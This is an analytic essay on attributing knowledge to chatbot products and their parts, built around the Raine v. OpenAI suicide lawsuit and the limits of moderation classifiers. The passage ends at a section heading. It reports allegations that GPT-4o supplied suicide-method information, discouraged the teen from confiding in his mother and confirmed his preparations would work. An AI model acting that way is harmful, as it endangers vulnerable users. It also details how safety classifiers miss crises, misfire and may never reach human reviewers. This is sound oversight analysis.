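# Attributing knowledge to composite AI products and their component models

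## The parts of a chatbot product and what it means to know

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude combines several programs with people the company employs to check some of what passes through them, though it looks to its user like a single correspondent. A large language model, the *generator*, writes the replies. Separate models, the *moderation classifiers*, score messages and images for categories such as self-harm, violence or hate. Other software stores old conversations, selects what to remember about a user and sometimes chooses which model will answer. These components and the human reviewers make up the *product stack*, and the company that builds and runs it is the *operator*.

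The name "ChatGPT" covers the whole stack, though people also use it for the generator alone. This ambiguity does little harm until somebody asks what the chatbot knew. Suppose a man types a message about wanting to hurt himself. A classifier scores the message above a set threshold for self-harm, and the software records a *flag*. The generator carries on as before, and no employee opens the conversation. After the man's death, a newspaper reports that the chatbot knew he was at risk. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, alleges something close to this in its lawsuit against OpenAI. In its public reply, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the complaint used selective portions of his chats that need more context.

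Which component, if any, knew? The answer depends on what each of them received, and on what knowing requires.

### One message through the stack

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates the language model from the product that wraps it. The generator receives the man's message as part of a *context*, which the product assembles from the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the new message and whatever the software has fetched from storage. The context is the model's working memory for one reply, and the context window limits its size. Lin distinguishes the context from two other things that people also call memory. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, hold a lossy compression of the training text and do not change while a user chats. External memory, such as profiles and logs, sits outside the model and reaches it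 only when another program copies a piece into the context.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the fetched material can include past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files and connected email. The software does not search a user's history for every reply, and it does not keep every detail. Something a user said three weeks ago may therefore be stored in full on OpenAI's servers but missing from the text used to generate tonight's answer. Users can read a summary of what the product remembers about them. They can also see a list of sources under some replies, which OpenAI warns may be incomplete.

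The message also goes to a classifier. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes checking prompts, completions (the generator's replies) and uploads with automated tools such as "an internal version of our /moderations API" (the interface through which other software calls the classifier). Outsiders can study only the public version. OpenAI's 2024 transparency report under the European Union's Digital Services Act mentions a "specially trained version" that runs on shared conversations, among other places. The public tool is therefore a guide only to the kind of output the internal one produces.

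According to OpenAI's developer guide, the public classifier takes in text or an image and returns an overall flag, a true-or-false value for each category, and a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the input contains content of that category. These results go to the software that requested them. A developer can also request scores together with a reply, and the generator still produces the reply normally. If the reply is streamed, the scores arrive after the last piece. This arrangement does not place the scores in the generator's context. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, useful for logging, routing or a review queue, and not as an automatic decision to block.

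Meanwhile the generator takes in the context and computes probabilities for the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. A sampling rule picks one, and this repeats until the reply is complete. The reply is then available to the user and to any classifier that checks outputs. The generator can respond to distress without a flag because it has the man's own words. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that since early 2023 the company has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and steer people toward help. It also acknowledges that this training can weaken over a long conversation, so a model that pointed to a hotline at first might give an answer that breaks the safeguards many messages later. One sentence from the user therefore reaches two components by separate paths, and either can respond to it when the other does not.

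An output classifier can block a finished reply. OpenAI acknowledged in the same 2025 post that some content had got through because the classifier rated it as less severe than it was. A classifier can also wrongly flag a careful refusal merely because the refusal discusses the harmful subject.

Other detections trigger a message on the user's screen. Anthropic tells users in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* that its crisis banner comes from "a separate detection system, not from Claude directly". OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a similar message that offers help when the company's systems detect content that may relate to distress. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full public description of such a design in a smaller product, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot Ash. Ash's risk classifier runs without access to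 the conversational model's internal state or outputs. A fast model picks out possibly relevant messages, and a slower language model confirms or rejects them. Confirmation alone triggers the banner, and it also puts the conversational model's outputs under closer monitoring for up to five turns. The banner can therefore appear while the conversational model continues an ordinary conversation, such as one about a crisis the user went through years ago. This mismatch is part of Ash's design, so a banner above a calm reply doesn't indicate that the conversational model ignored a warning.

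Logs are another part of the product. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations stay on the account until the user deletes them, and OpenAI may keep even "temporary" chats for up to 30 days for safety, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The 2024 transparency report describes an automated system that also keeps a history of each account's policy violations and sends warnings. OpenAI limits human access to authorized staff and contractors, who may open user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve models if the user has not opted out. A fair number of people could therefore read a log in principle, though possibly none of them ever does.

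The stack may also change which model answers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced a plan to route some conversations that show acute distress to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced a more direct path from detection to generator through "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that a separate model writes and that ChatGPT can use in later chats.

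Human review is the last step, and it may not happen. OpenAI's descriptions of it vary. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post mainly about violence, says that trained personnel assess a flagged account or conversation in context, looking at the surrounding exchange and at patterns over time. *Transparency & content moderation*, which the company updated six days later, says that the team "may review" flagged content. The weaker wording is safer to rely on, particularly for self-harm, because in August 2025 OpenAI described human review only for users who planned to harm others. Since May 2026 adults have been able to name a trusted contact whom the company may alert. In *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that a trained person will review every such alert before it is sent, ideally within an hour. However, under the rules in OpenAI's *Trusted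 contacts in ChatGPT*, the conversation goes to reviewers only if the product has first told the user that it may notify the contact.

Outsiders can see some of the links between these components and must guess at others. Official reporting is of limited help. For example, OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers automated tools and human oversight in two sentences and refers readers to data templates for the formal disclosures.

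| Link in ChatGPT | What OpenAI has published | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory to generator | The possible sources, and some of those behind a given reply | Which stored passages entered the context |
| Safety monitoring to generator | Safety summaries for later chats | Whether the score on a message ever enters the context for the reply to that message |
| Output classifier to screen | Blocking of replies that the classifier catches | Where the thresholds sit |
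| Classifier to human reviewers | Staff may review flagged content | Which scores open a case, and what share of self-harm flags a person reads |
| Logs to staff | Four permitted reasons for access | Whether anyone opened a particular chat, though the company records all access |

For the man in the example, the link from safety monitoring to the generator matters most. If his score never entered the context, the generator received his words without any warning about them. The company's access records matter nearly as much because they could show whether any employee saw the conversation. A court can order a company to produce such records.

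### What it takes to know something

English speakers use "know" for acquaintance with a person and for skills such as swimming. The disputes over chatbots are mostly about knowing *that* something is so, which philosophers call propositional knowledge. Rebus Community's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a textbook chapter, traces the usual account to Plato. In his dialogue *Meno*, Socrates holds that a correct opinion becomes knowledge only once it is "tied down" by an explanation of why it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the modern version: a subject S knows that *p* if and only if *p* is true, S believes that *p*, and S is justified in believing that *p*.

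If a user was not at risk, nobody knew that he was, however many alarms went off, because only truths can be known. A filing cabinet full of true statements knows none of them because it has no beliefs. A lucky guess isn't knowledge either, because it lacks justification.

Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that the three conditions are still not enough for knowledge. A reviewer might read a farewell note in a flagged chat and conclude that the user is in danger, when the note is a passage from a play he is writing. If he is in danger for reasons that appear nowhere in the chat, her belief is justified but true only by luck, and most philosophers would deny that she knew. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports no consensus that any proposed repair has succeeded, and some philosophers doubt that knowledge can be analyzed at all. For most of the cases here, it is enough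 to say that knowledge requires at least a true, justified belief and some connection to the facts that rules out this kind of luck.

Several neighbouring states fall short of that minimum or differ from it:

- *Information* requires no believer. The log holds the man's exact words, more information about him than any employee has, and believes nothing.
- *Detection* requires only that a component's state vary reliably with some feature of its input. A smoke alarm detects smoke, and a classifier can detect self-harm content in the same sense whether or not anything happens next.
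- *Belief* involves taking something to be true and being ready to reason and act on it. It can be false.
- *Awareness* concerns what is before the mind at the moment. A reviewer who read the chat on Monday may still know on Thursday what it contained without giving it a thought.
- *Understanding* means seeing how facts bear on one another. Someone can know every word of a message and miss that it is a goodbye.

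The generator is a harder case because its replies are fluent and often apt. Lin attributes functional understanding to such models, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, but not unified beliefs or intentions. He accepts a word like "belief" for a language model only when the speaker specifies the functional role it stands for. This allows a modest sense in which a generator knows things, but anyone who uses that sense has to say what the generator must be able to do to count as knowing.

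Being able to find something out is also different from knowing it. The owner of a telephone directory can look up any number in it but knows hardly any of them. An operator with a searchable log is in the same position toward most of its users. An employee with the right permission could have learned what the man wrote, but no employee knew it if none looked. The law sometimes treats a party as knowing what it should have found out, which is called *constructive knowledge*. This is a judgment about what the party ought to have done, and it can be correct even when nobody in the company had the belief.

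### Three propositions that one flag can suggest

"The chatbot knew" also leaves open *what* it knew. A single flag can suggest any of three propositions:

- This message contains self-harm content.
- This person is at risk.
- This person needs intervention now.

The categories in OpenAI's public classifier correspond to the claim about the message. The general self-harm category covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and another covers instructions for it. The self-harm intent category comes closest to describing a person. It covers content whose speaker expresses that they are engaging in self-harm or intend to, but it still describes only what the text expresses. The speaker may be a character in a story, or a friend whose message the user has pasted in to ask for advice.

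Operators deliberately build their detectors to catch such texts. In its account of how it protects users' well-being, Anthropic says that its classifier flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. Its published protocol also includes users who want guidance on helping somebody else. In all these cases the flag can be correct while the user is in no danger. A company that wants to offer a helpline number generously has good reason to flag this broadly, but doing so makes each flag weaker evidence about the person typing.

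The inference also fails in the other direction. A person at risk may send a message with no self-harm content. OpenAI's May 2026 post on safety summaries starts from the problem that an ordinary-looking request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. A component that processes one message at a time could classify every message correctly and still miss the danger. To justify a belief about the person, someone or something has to consider the messages together, and often needs facts about the person's life that no message contains.

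The claim about intervention requires still more, because it depends on how soon harm might come and whether someone is already helping. It also contains a judgment about what ought to be done, which no score can supply. Anthropic's protocol refers to methods for evaluating the "specificity and imminency" of suicide risk as part of the company's procedures for concerns raised outside its normal automated detection, such as reports from users. OpenAI's trusted-contact reviewers also make judgments relevant to intervention. They must determine whether a conversation *may* indicate a serious safety concern, and OpenAI cautions that the resulting alert may not reflect exactly what the person is experiencing. Although these reviewers have read the conversation and can act on it, OpenAI does not present their finding as knowledge that the person is in danger.

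## What each component registered in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, later found his ChatGPT conversations on his devices. On August 26 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, among other claims. *Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025) alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was writing about suicide by December. It alleges that over the next months the chatbot gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a farewell letter. He also told it about several attempts. The generator was GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time.

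The Raines vouch from personal knowledge only for what they did and experienced themselves. They plead everything else, including their account of OpenAI's internal systems, "upon information and belief", a legal formula for what a party believes but did not witness. Most of that account is in paragraphs 69 to 73, under a heading in which they allege that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's crisis in real time. The sentences there are usually about "the system" or "OpenAI's systems", so a reader has to work out which component each one describes.

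### The allegations sorted by component

| Component | What the Raines allege | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier (text) | 377 messages flagged for self-harm, 181 of them scoring over 50% and 23 over 90%; two or three flags a week in December 2024, over 20 a week by April 2025 | When the scoring took place, and which version of the classifier did it |
| Moderation classifier (images) | A self-harm score of 0% for the last photograph | The scores of earlier photographs |
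| Memory | Adam was 16 and had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline" | Which replies drew on these entries |
| Usage analytics | An average of 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, often past 2 a.m.; mental-health themes in 67% of conversations | What sorted the conversations by theme |
| Generator | Replies that spoke of "active suicidal ideation" and, on the last night, "I know what you're asking" | How much of his history was in its context |
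| Human reviewers | OpenAI was able to send messages to them | Whether anyone read one |

By these figures, 196 of the 377 flagged messages scored 50% or less. A count of flags therefore combines messages the classifier scored very high with many it scored much lower. It is also unclear from paragraph 70 whose messages they were, because the preceding sentence is about ChatGPT's replies, but a later paragraph describes all 377 as Adam's.

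The rise in weekly flags may reflect worsening distress, heavier use, or both. Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, also alleges that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If "chats" means messages, his total use grew about as fast as the flags did, and the flagged share of his messages may hardly have changed. Software that measured only that share might detect nothing unusual, although a parent or clinician would find twenty flagged messages a week alarming at any share.

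Paragraph 70 places "nearly 4 hours daily" on the platform in the memory system, and paragraph 73 places 3.7 hours a day in user analytics. These are probably the same measurement, but where OpenAI stored it matters. The Raines allege that GPT-4o used stored memories to shape its replies, but they do not describe any way for the analytics to reach it. The memory entry about his age could therefore in principle have reached GPT-4o, while the figure for his hours may have been in a database that had no effect on the conversation.

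The generator came closest to making a claim about Adam himself, whereas a self-harm flag classifies a message. On March 10 he asked whether it would consider him suicidal, and it replied that what he described "falls into suicidal ideation". When he added that he had prepared for an attempt many times, it wrote that this "sounds like active suicidal ideation". Adam had supplied the word "suicidal" in his question, and whether a language model's apt answer shows that it knows anything is a separate question.

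The Raines' only allegation about human reviewers is that OpenAI could "flag messages for human review". Their account of the monitoring does not mention any employee opening Adam's conversations. One would expect this from OpenAI's own description in August 2025, which mentioned human review only for users who planned to harm others.

### The photographs of injuries

According to paragraph 71, "the system" "correctly identified" injuries in a photograph from March and recognized fresh wounds in others from April. The paragraph attributes this to "OpenAI's image recognition", which could mean either the moderation classifier or the generator.

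The classifier is less likely than GPT-4o to have registered the injury, because the flags and scores it returns don't describe an injury or suggest a cause. GPT-4o processes images as well as text and can do both, and the replies that the Raines quote appear to be the source of the claim. In March, GPT-4o told Adam that a mark was noticeable and looked like "irritation or a pressure mark". In April, it gave him first-aid advice.

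Even those replies don't fully support the Raines' conclusions. The March reply, as quoted, does not connect the mark with a suicide attempt. Adam had also just written that he had made one, so that information was in the generator's context regardless of the photograph. The Raines report no moderation score for any of these pictures, although they report one for the last image. Most likely, the generator responded to the injuries and "correctly identified" is the lawyers' interpretation of what it wrote.

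### The last photograph

In the early hours of April 11, Adam uploaded a photograph of what he had prepared. Raine and Raine describe the picture as showing an object in his room and mention no person or injury in it. They allege that it scored 0% for self-harm risk "according to OpenAI's Moderation API". A few messages later, the generator wrote, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it." In the same reply, it confirmed that his preparations could work and mentioned a date he had earlier given for his suicide.

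According to the allegations, the classifier did not flag the image, but the language model's words fitted the situation. People who read about such cases tend to assume the opposite, that the safeguard detected the danger while the language model responded without understanding it.

The order of the messages weakens the contrast somewhat. In a later paragraph, the Raines present "I know what you're asking" as the generator's response to the photograph, but their fuller transcript, in paragraph 67, shows several messages in between. The generator first treated the picture as a practical matter, approving of what he had made and offering to improve it. When he asked whether it would work on a person, the generator gave a technical answer and added that he could talk if he had another reason for asking. It wrote that it knew what he was asking only after he had stated the purpose in words.

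The two components also had different inputs. The classifier's 0% score was for a single image. The generator had that image, the accompanying text and at least some of what Adam had told it before, as the mention of the date shows. The Raines do not specify whether the date came from earlier in the same conversation or from stored memory. They give no scores for the text messages he sent around the time of the photograph, and the classifier may well have flagged one of those. They argue that "the system had months of context" by then, but stored conversations could not help a classifier that receives only a single picture.

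The narrower contrast still holds despite these points. The generator received a plain statement of what Adam intended and its reply acknowledged it, while the only classifier result alleged for that night is a score of zero. If the allegation is right, anyone watching only the image scores would have seen no warning about the picture.

### What an analysis "would have revealed"

Paragraphs 69 and 70 of the complaint are in the past tense. OpenAI's technology "analyzed every message", and the system "flagged" and "recorded". Paragraph 72 switches to the conditional, saying that the technology "could" examine patterns across whole conversations and that this analysis, applied to Adam's chats, "would have revealed" increasing isolation, research into methods, farewells and a timeline. The Raines do not allege in that paragraph that OpenAI ever ran this analysis on his chats. They offer a finding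 that nobody made at the time as proof of what the company was able to find.

The same caution applies to the increase in flags, which Raine and Raine call "unmistakable". A classifier that scores messages one at a time does not track trends, so another program or a person has to add up its results by week and compare them. OpenAI had such a program in some form, since its 2024 transparency report describes an automated history of each account's policy violations. The allegations in these paragraphs do not cover whether that history included Adam's flags. An outsider cannot reconstruct the trend from the published figures. The 377 flags average about 20 a week from the start of December to the day he died. A weekly count that began at two or three must therefore have gone well above 20 at some point, but the Raines do not show when.

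The complaint describes some states that a component was allegedly in, such as a flag on a message or a memory entry with Adam Raine's age. It also describes patterns that someone could have found by combining those states. One such pattern is the "deteriorating mental state" that the Raines say the monitoring systems "documented".

### Where the scores came from

All of this assumes that the scores existed while Adam was alive. The complaint doesn't explain how his parents' lawyers obtained them. OpenAI's production software may have created them as he typed, or someone may have run the transcripts after his death through the moderation tool that any developer can use.

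Paragraphs 69 to 71 seem to describe production records, since the Raines write of monitoring "in real-time" and of what OpenAI's own systems "recorded". OpenAI has said publicly that it checks prompts with an internal version of its moderation tool, so production scores for Adam's messages quite possibly exist. Matthew Raine (2025) testified to the US Senate that his son was one of the users whose messages about suicide are "flagged internally at OpenAI", but he did not explain how he knew this.

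Other details suggest a later run:

- The figures were already in the first filing, before the Raines could have obtained OpenAI's internal records through the ordinary exchange of evidence in the lawsuit. The source they do describe is Adam's own devices.
- "Moderation API" is the name of the public tool, and a self-harm score for a single image is the kind of result it returns.
- The Raines also credit OpenAI's systems with having "tracked" 213 mentions of suicide. Anyone with the transcripts could get that number from a word search, so their use of "tracked" is weak evidence that OpenAI did the counting.
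- Paragraph 69 introduces the numbers as "the following analysis".

Later documents do not settle the matter. The amended complaint repeats the five paragraphs, now numbered 73 to 77, without naming a source for the scores. It adds an allegation, reported by Ostrovsky (2025) in TIME, that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards on conversations about self-harm in the months before Adam's death. That allegation concerns a decision OpenAI made for all users and does not show what any component registered about Adam. The amended complaint also mentions a tenfold increase in messages "containing self-harm language", which Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* describes as an increase in "self-harm flags for Adam's account". The center was an expert consultant to the family's lawyers, and its wording suggests that the flags came from OpenAI's records, but it does not identify who computed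 them.

Press reports repeated the numbers with more certainty than their source supports. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI's systems "found 377 messages" that fell within the company's designation of self-harm content. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, published on the day of the filing, described the 213 mentions of suicide as "flagged" by OpenAI's monitoring system. Both reports drew on the complaint, so they do not independently confirm it. Tech Policy Press more carefully described "an analysis of the performance of text and image risk assessments", which would fit a test done afterwards.

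The question is unresolved. The timing and vocabulary make a later run somewhat more likely, but the family may have had access to account records that the complaint does not describe.

If the numbers come from production logs, a component of the product flagged 377 messages during Adam's life, and one can ask where those flags went. If they come from a later run, they show what a publicly available tool returns when given his messages. Like the analysis that "would have revealed" the warning signs, they would then be evidence of what OpenAI could have detected, and perhaps should have. The 0% for the last photograph would be similarly uncertain, because the internal version of the classifier might have scored the picture differently or never received it.

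### OpenAI's answer and the coordinated cases

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company stated that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot that people in his life ignored him when he reached out to them. Claims Journal (2025) reports OpenAI's position that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. OpenAI also pleaded "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen's death*, which takes the wording from an NBC report. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the family, told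 PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability.

These points concern causation and blame, and do not clarify where the scores came from. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, an aggregator's summary, calls the filing a general denial, which disputes a complaint's allegations as a whole. If that is correct, OpenAI could contest the 377 flags without explaining what its own records contain.

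The hundred referrals are evidence about the generator, because OpenAI says they appear in the chat history and they were presumably part of the replies Adam read. The Raines accept that there were some, and describe crisis resources and gentle suggestions to seek help, after which the conversation continued. Both sides therefore agree that the generator repeatedly answered Adam in ways suited to a person in distress. They disagree about the rest of what it wrote and about its effect. Nobody has published a comparison of the referrals with the flags, so an outsider cannot tell whether the highest-scoring messages were the ones that drew a referral.

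OpenAI submitted the transcripts to the court under seal because the material was sensitive. On December 17, 2025, it reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. Full transcripts would let readers check the generator's replies, including the order of messages on the last night, but would not by themselves show what a classifier returned.

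The case is now part of a larger proceeding. At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy ordered the California suits against OpenAI to be coordinated, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, including Adam's. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and reported that Murphy stayed them until a trial judge was assigned. Judge Ethan P. Schulman now presides over the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* in San Francisco. In August he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which also lists Microsoft as a defendant.

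Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1, 2026. The parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI maintains that it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules of product liability. The families reply that choices such as prioritizing emotional intimacy over safety are defects in a product's design.

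The coordinated cases will also share discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's records. The useful records for the scores in the Raine complaint would show when OpenAI's software created each score, which version of the classifier produced it, and whether any flag was passed to another program or to an employee.

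## What a moderation classifier's score amounts to

Even if those records show that OpenAI's software scored Adam Raine's messages as he typed them, someone would still have to interpret the scores. OpenAI did not train the classifier to estimate the chance that a writer is in danger, so a reader who sees "90%" beside a message about suicide should not take it for a 90% chance of that.

### From a message to a score and a flag

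*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the building of an early version of OpenAI's moderation model. The team started with a small GPT language model, which splits text into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer revises those numbers using the surrounding text. The team replaced the last layer, which predicts the next token, with eight small networks, one for each category. Each of these networks produces one number, the score. Annotators had labelled example texts by category, and training adjusted the model until its scores came close to their labels.

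The labels therefore determine what a score measures. In 2022 the self-harm label meant that a text graphically described self-harm or supported it. Real examples were so rare that the team had GPT-3 write some, and one prompt was for a forum post about self-harm narrated by a friend. A classifier trained on such posts should give them high scores even if the narrator is in no danger.

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) states that the current public model can score an image alone or together with text. Adam's last photograph showed only an object, according to his parents, so the alleged score of 0% could have been defensible for the image alone, even though it would have been wrong as an assessment of Adam.

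The score threshold for a flag need not be 50%. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the tool flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. A low threshold for self-harm would explain how more than half of the flags in the Raine complaint could have scores of 50% or less. Lowering a threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms. OpenAI warns developers that they may have to adjust score-based rules when it upgrades the model, so the same message might be flagged one month and not the next.

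A classifier's score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability only if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 really belong to the category, and likewise for every other score. To measure calibration error, researchers group predictions of similar confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share that were correct, and average the gaps. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports average gaps of 25 to 32 percentage points for four classifiers that other developers built for similar purposes. Calibration can also depend on the kind of text being scored. For Llama-Guard, one of the four, the gap ranged from about 10 points on one chatbot's replies to 49 on another's.

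OpenAI says it calibrated its 2024 model so that scores better represent "the probability that a piece of content violates the relevant policies", but it did not publish a calibration error with that claim. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, nine in ten messages scored 0.9 would belong in the category, but the share of their writers who are in danger could be far lower.

### The 99.8% figure

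The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) alleges that, according to OpenAI's own documentation, the moderation tool can detect self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy". The complaint cites no particular document for this figure. The figure does not appear in OpenAI's developer guide or in its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which lists test results for the public model.

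Those results use a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, and *recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. AUPRC summarizes precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The public model scored 0.841 for self-harm in general, 0.826 for self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. These scores don't convert directly into a percentage of correct answers, but they are well short of perfect. They come from public test texts, and real traffic may be harder. In experiments by Markov and colleagues, the best self-harm result on OpenAI's own traffic was 0.63, while their model reached 0.81 on public texts.

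OpenAI publishes near-perfect self-harm scores for the replies its models generate. The *GPT-4.5 system card* describes a metric called "not_unsafe", which checks that a reply contains nothing unsafe under OpenAI's policy. *ChatGPT agent* reports a score of 1.000 on that metric for self-harm. The metric does not measure whether a classifier detects anything. The Raines' lawyers may have taken their figure from a table of this kind, but its origin is unknown.

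An accuracy of 99.8% would not be impressive in any case. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right about self-harm in 99.96% of them.

An outside test is more informative. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), Nelson, Wong and colleagues ran OpenAI's public classifier on two sets of single messages that clinicians had labelled. In a set of 1,800 simulated messages, half of them about a mental-health crisis, the classifier caught 42% of the crises. The figure is low partly because the classifier has no category for some crises, such as neglect and psychosis, but it also missed about a third of the messages about suicide. In a set of 794 human-written messages from a dataset by the chipmaker NVIDIA, it caught 88% of the crises. It wrongly flagged one of 900 harmless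 messages in the simulated set and 40 of 397 in the NVIDIA set. The harmless simulated messages were about things such as appointments and insurance, which are probably easier to tell apart from a crisis. Most of the team work for Verily, whose own filter performed best in the study.

### Whether detection is knowledge

These errors don't by themselves rule out knowledge, since people also misread messages. Some accounts of knowledge require little more than a reliable link between a state and a fact. Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) gives one. Dretske defines a signal as carrying the information that *s* is *F* if the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and less than 1 without the signal. A working thermometer carries information about the temperature whether or not anybody looks at it. For him, knowledge is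 belief caused by such information. He also held that forming a belief means keeping one item of information and discarding the rest. A flag similarly reduces a long message to a yes or no about self-harm.

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a thermostat can have beliefs, namely that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people predict, repair or improve the machine. An engineer who says that the classifier "thinks" a war novel is a threat is using the word in roughly this way.

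Alvin Goldman's 1979 account of reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can give reasons. D. M. Armstrong had earlier compared simple perceptual knowledge to the reading of a good thermometer. A classifier that is usually right about self-harm content would appear to satisfy both accounts.

However, Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, and a classifier that flags 40 of 397 harmless messages does not meet it. He also required a belief to help control what its owner does, which a flag that is only logged does not do. Goldman and Armstrong explain what turns a belief into knowledge, but they do not hold that every reliable device has beliefs. It is also unclear which process should count as reliable. The same OpenAI classifier caught 42% of crises in one set of messages and 88% in another,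 so its reliability depends on which messages are considered.

Some evidence also suggests that a classifier can score a text without understanding it. Markov and colleagues deleted pieces of their training texts while the score stayed above 0.8, which cut the average text from 722 characters to 16. Nearly all the remaining fragments were objectionable, so the classifier had usually detected something relevant, but it could give a high score without the rest of the text. The newer model is based on GPT-4o and may represent much more, including who is speaking, but it still outputs only categories and scores.

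Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) points out that a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things does not infer that they are coloured or that they are not green. A reviewer who believes that a user is suicidal does draw inferences. She reads his later messages differently, expects him to be vulnerable tomorrow, and changes her mind if she learns that he is rehearsing a play. A self-harm score, like the parrot's squawk, leads to none of these steps unless another program or a person takes them. Because the public classifier scores each request separately, it also has no representation of the user as a person with a history.

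A thermometer and a smoke alarm are useful tests of both positions. The thermometer is reliable and carries information, yet hardly anyone would say that it knows the temperature. The smoke alarm also gives a yes-or-no answer and wakes people up. If that were enough for knowledge, the alarm would know that the kitchen was on fire, even though it makes the same noise for burnt toast and nothing else it does depends on the difference.

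Requiring inference can rule out too much, however. A dog that smells smoke cannot state its reasons, but it may refuse to enter the room, wake its owner, and settle down once somebody removes the burning toast. Many people would say the dog knows something is burning, because the smell guides many different responses. The classifier is much more like the alarm than the dog. It *detects* self-harm content, and calling this a "belief" in McCarthy's sense is harmless shorthand as long as nobody concludes that the classifier knew something about a person.

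### From one flag to a person at risk

How strongly a flag indicates that a user is at risk depends heavily on the share of users who are at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

The following illustrative calculation treats those 15 as the people at risk, although some people at risk show no such signs and some who show them are safe. It also assumes a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% *specificity*, meaning that it leaves 99% of the other users unflagged.

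- Of the 15 users at risk, the classifier flags about 14.
- Of the other 9,985, it wrongly flags about 100.
- The chance that a flagged user is at risk is therefore 14.25 / (14.25 + 99.85), or about 12%.

One flag has raised the probability that a user is at risk more than eightyfold, but about seven in eight flagged users are still not at risk. OpenAI compares its own measurements to tests for rare diseases, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

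Small changes in specificity make a large difference to how often a flag is correct. Nelson and colleagues projected that if 0.5% of messages showed a crisis, 68% of flags from OpenAI's public classifier would be correct at the specificity they measured on the simulated messages, but only 4% at the specificity they measured on the NVIDIA set.

A second flag can greatly raise the probability that a user is at risk. In the illustration, each flag multiplies the odds of risk by 95, the 95% chance of flagging a user at risk divided by the 1% chance of flagging anyone else. The odds are about 1 to 7 after one flag and about 13.6 to 1 after two, a probability of 93%. This holds only if the two flags are independent, meaning that a wrong first flag doesn't make a wrong second flag more likely.

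### Many flags on one user

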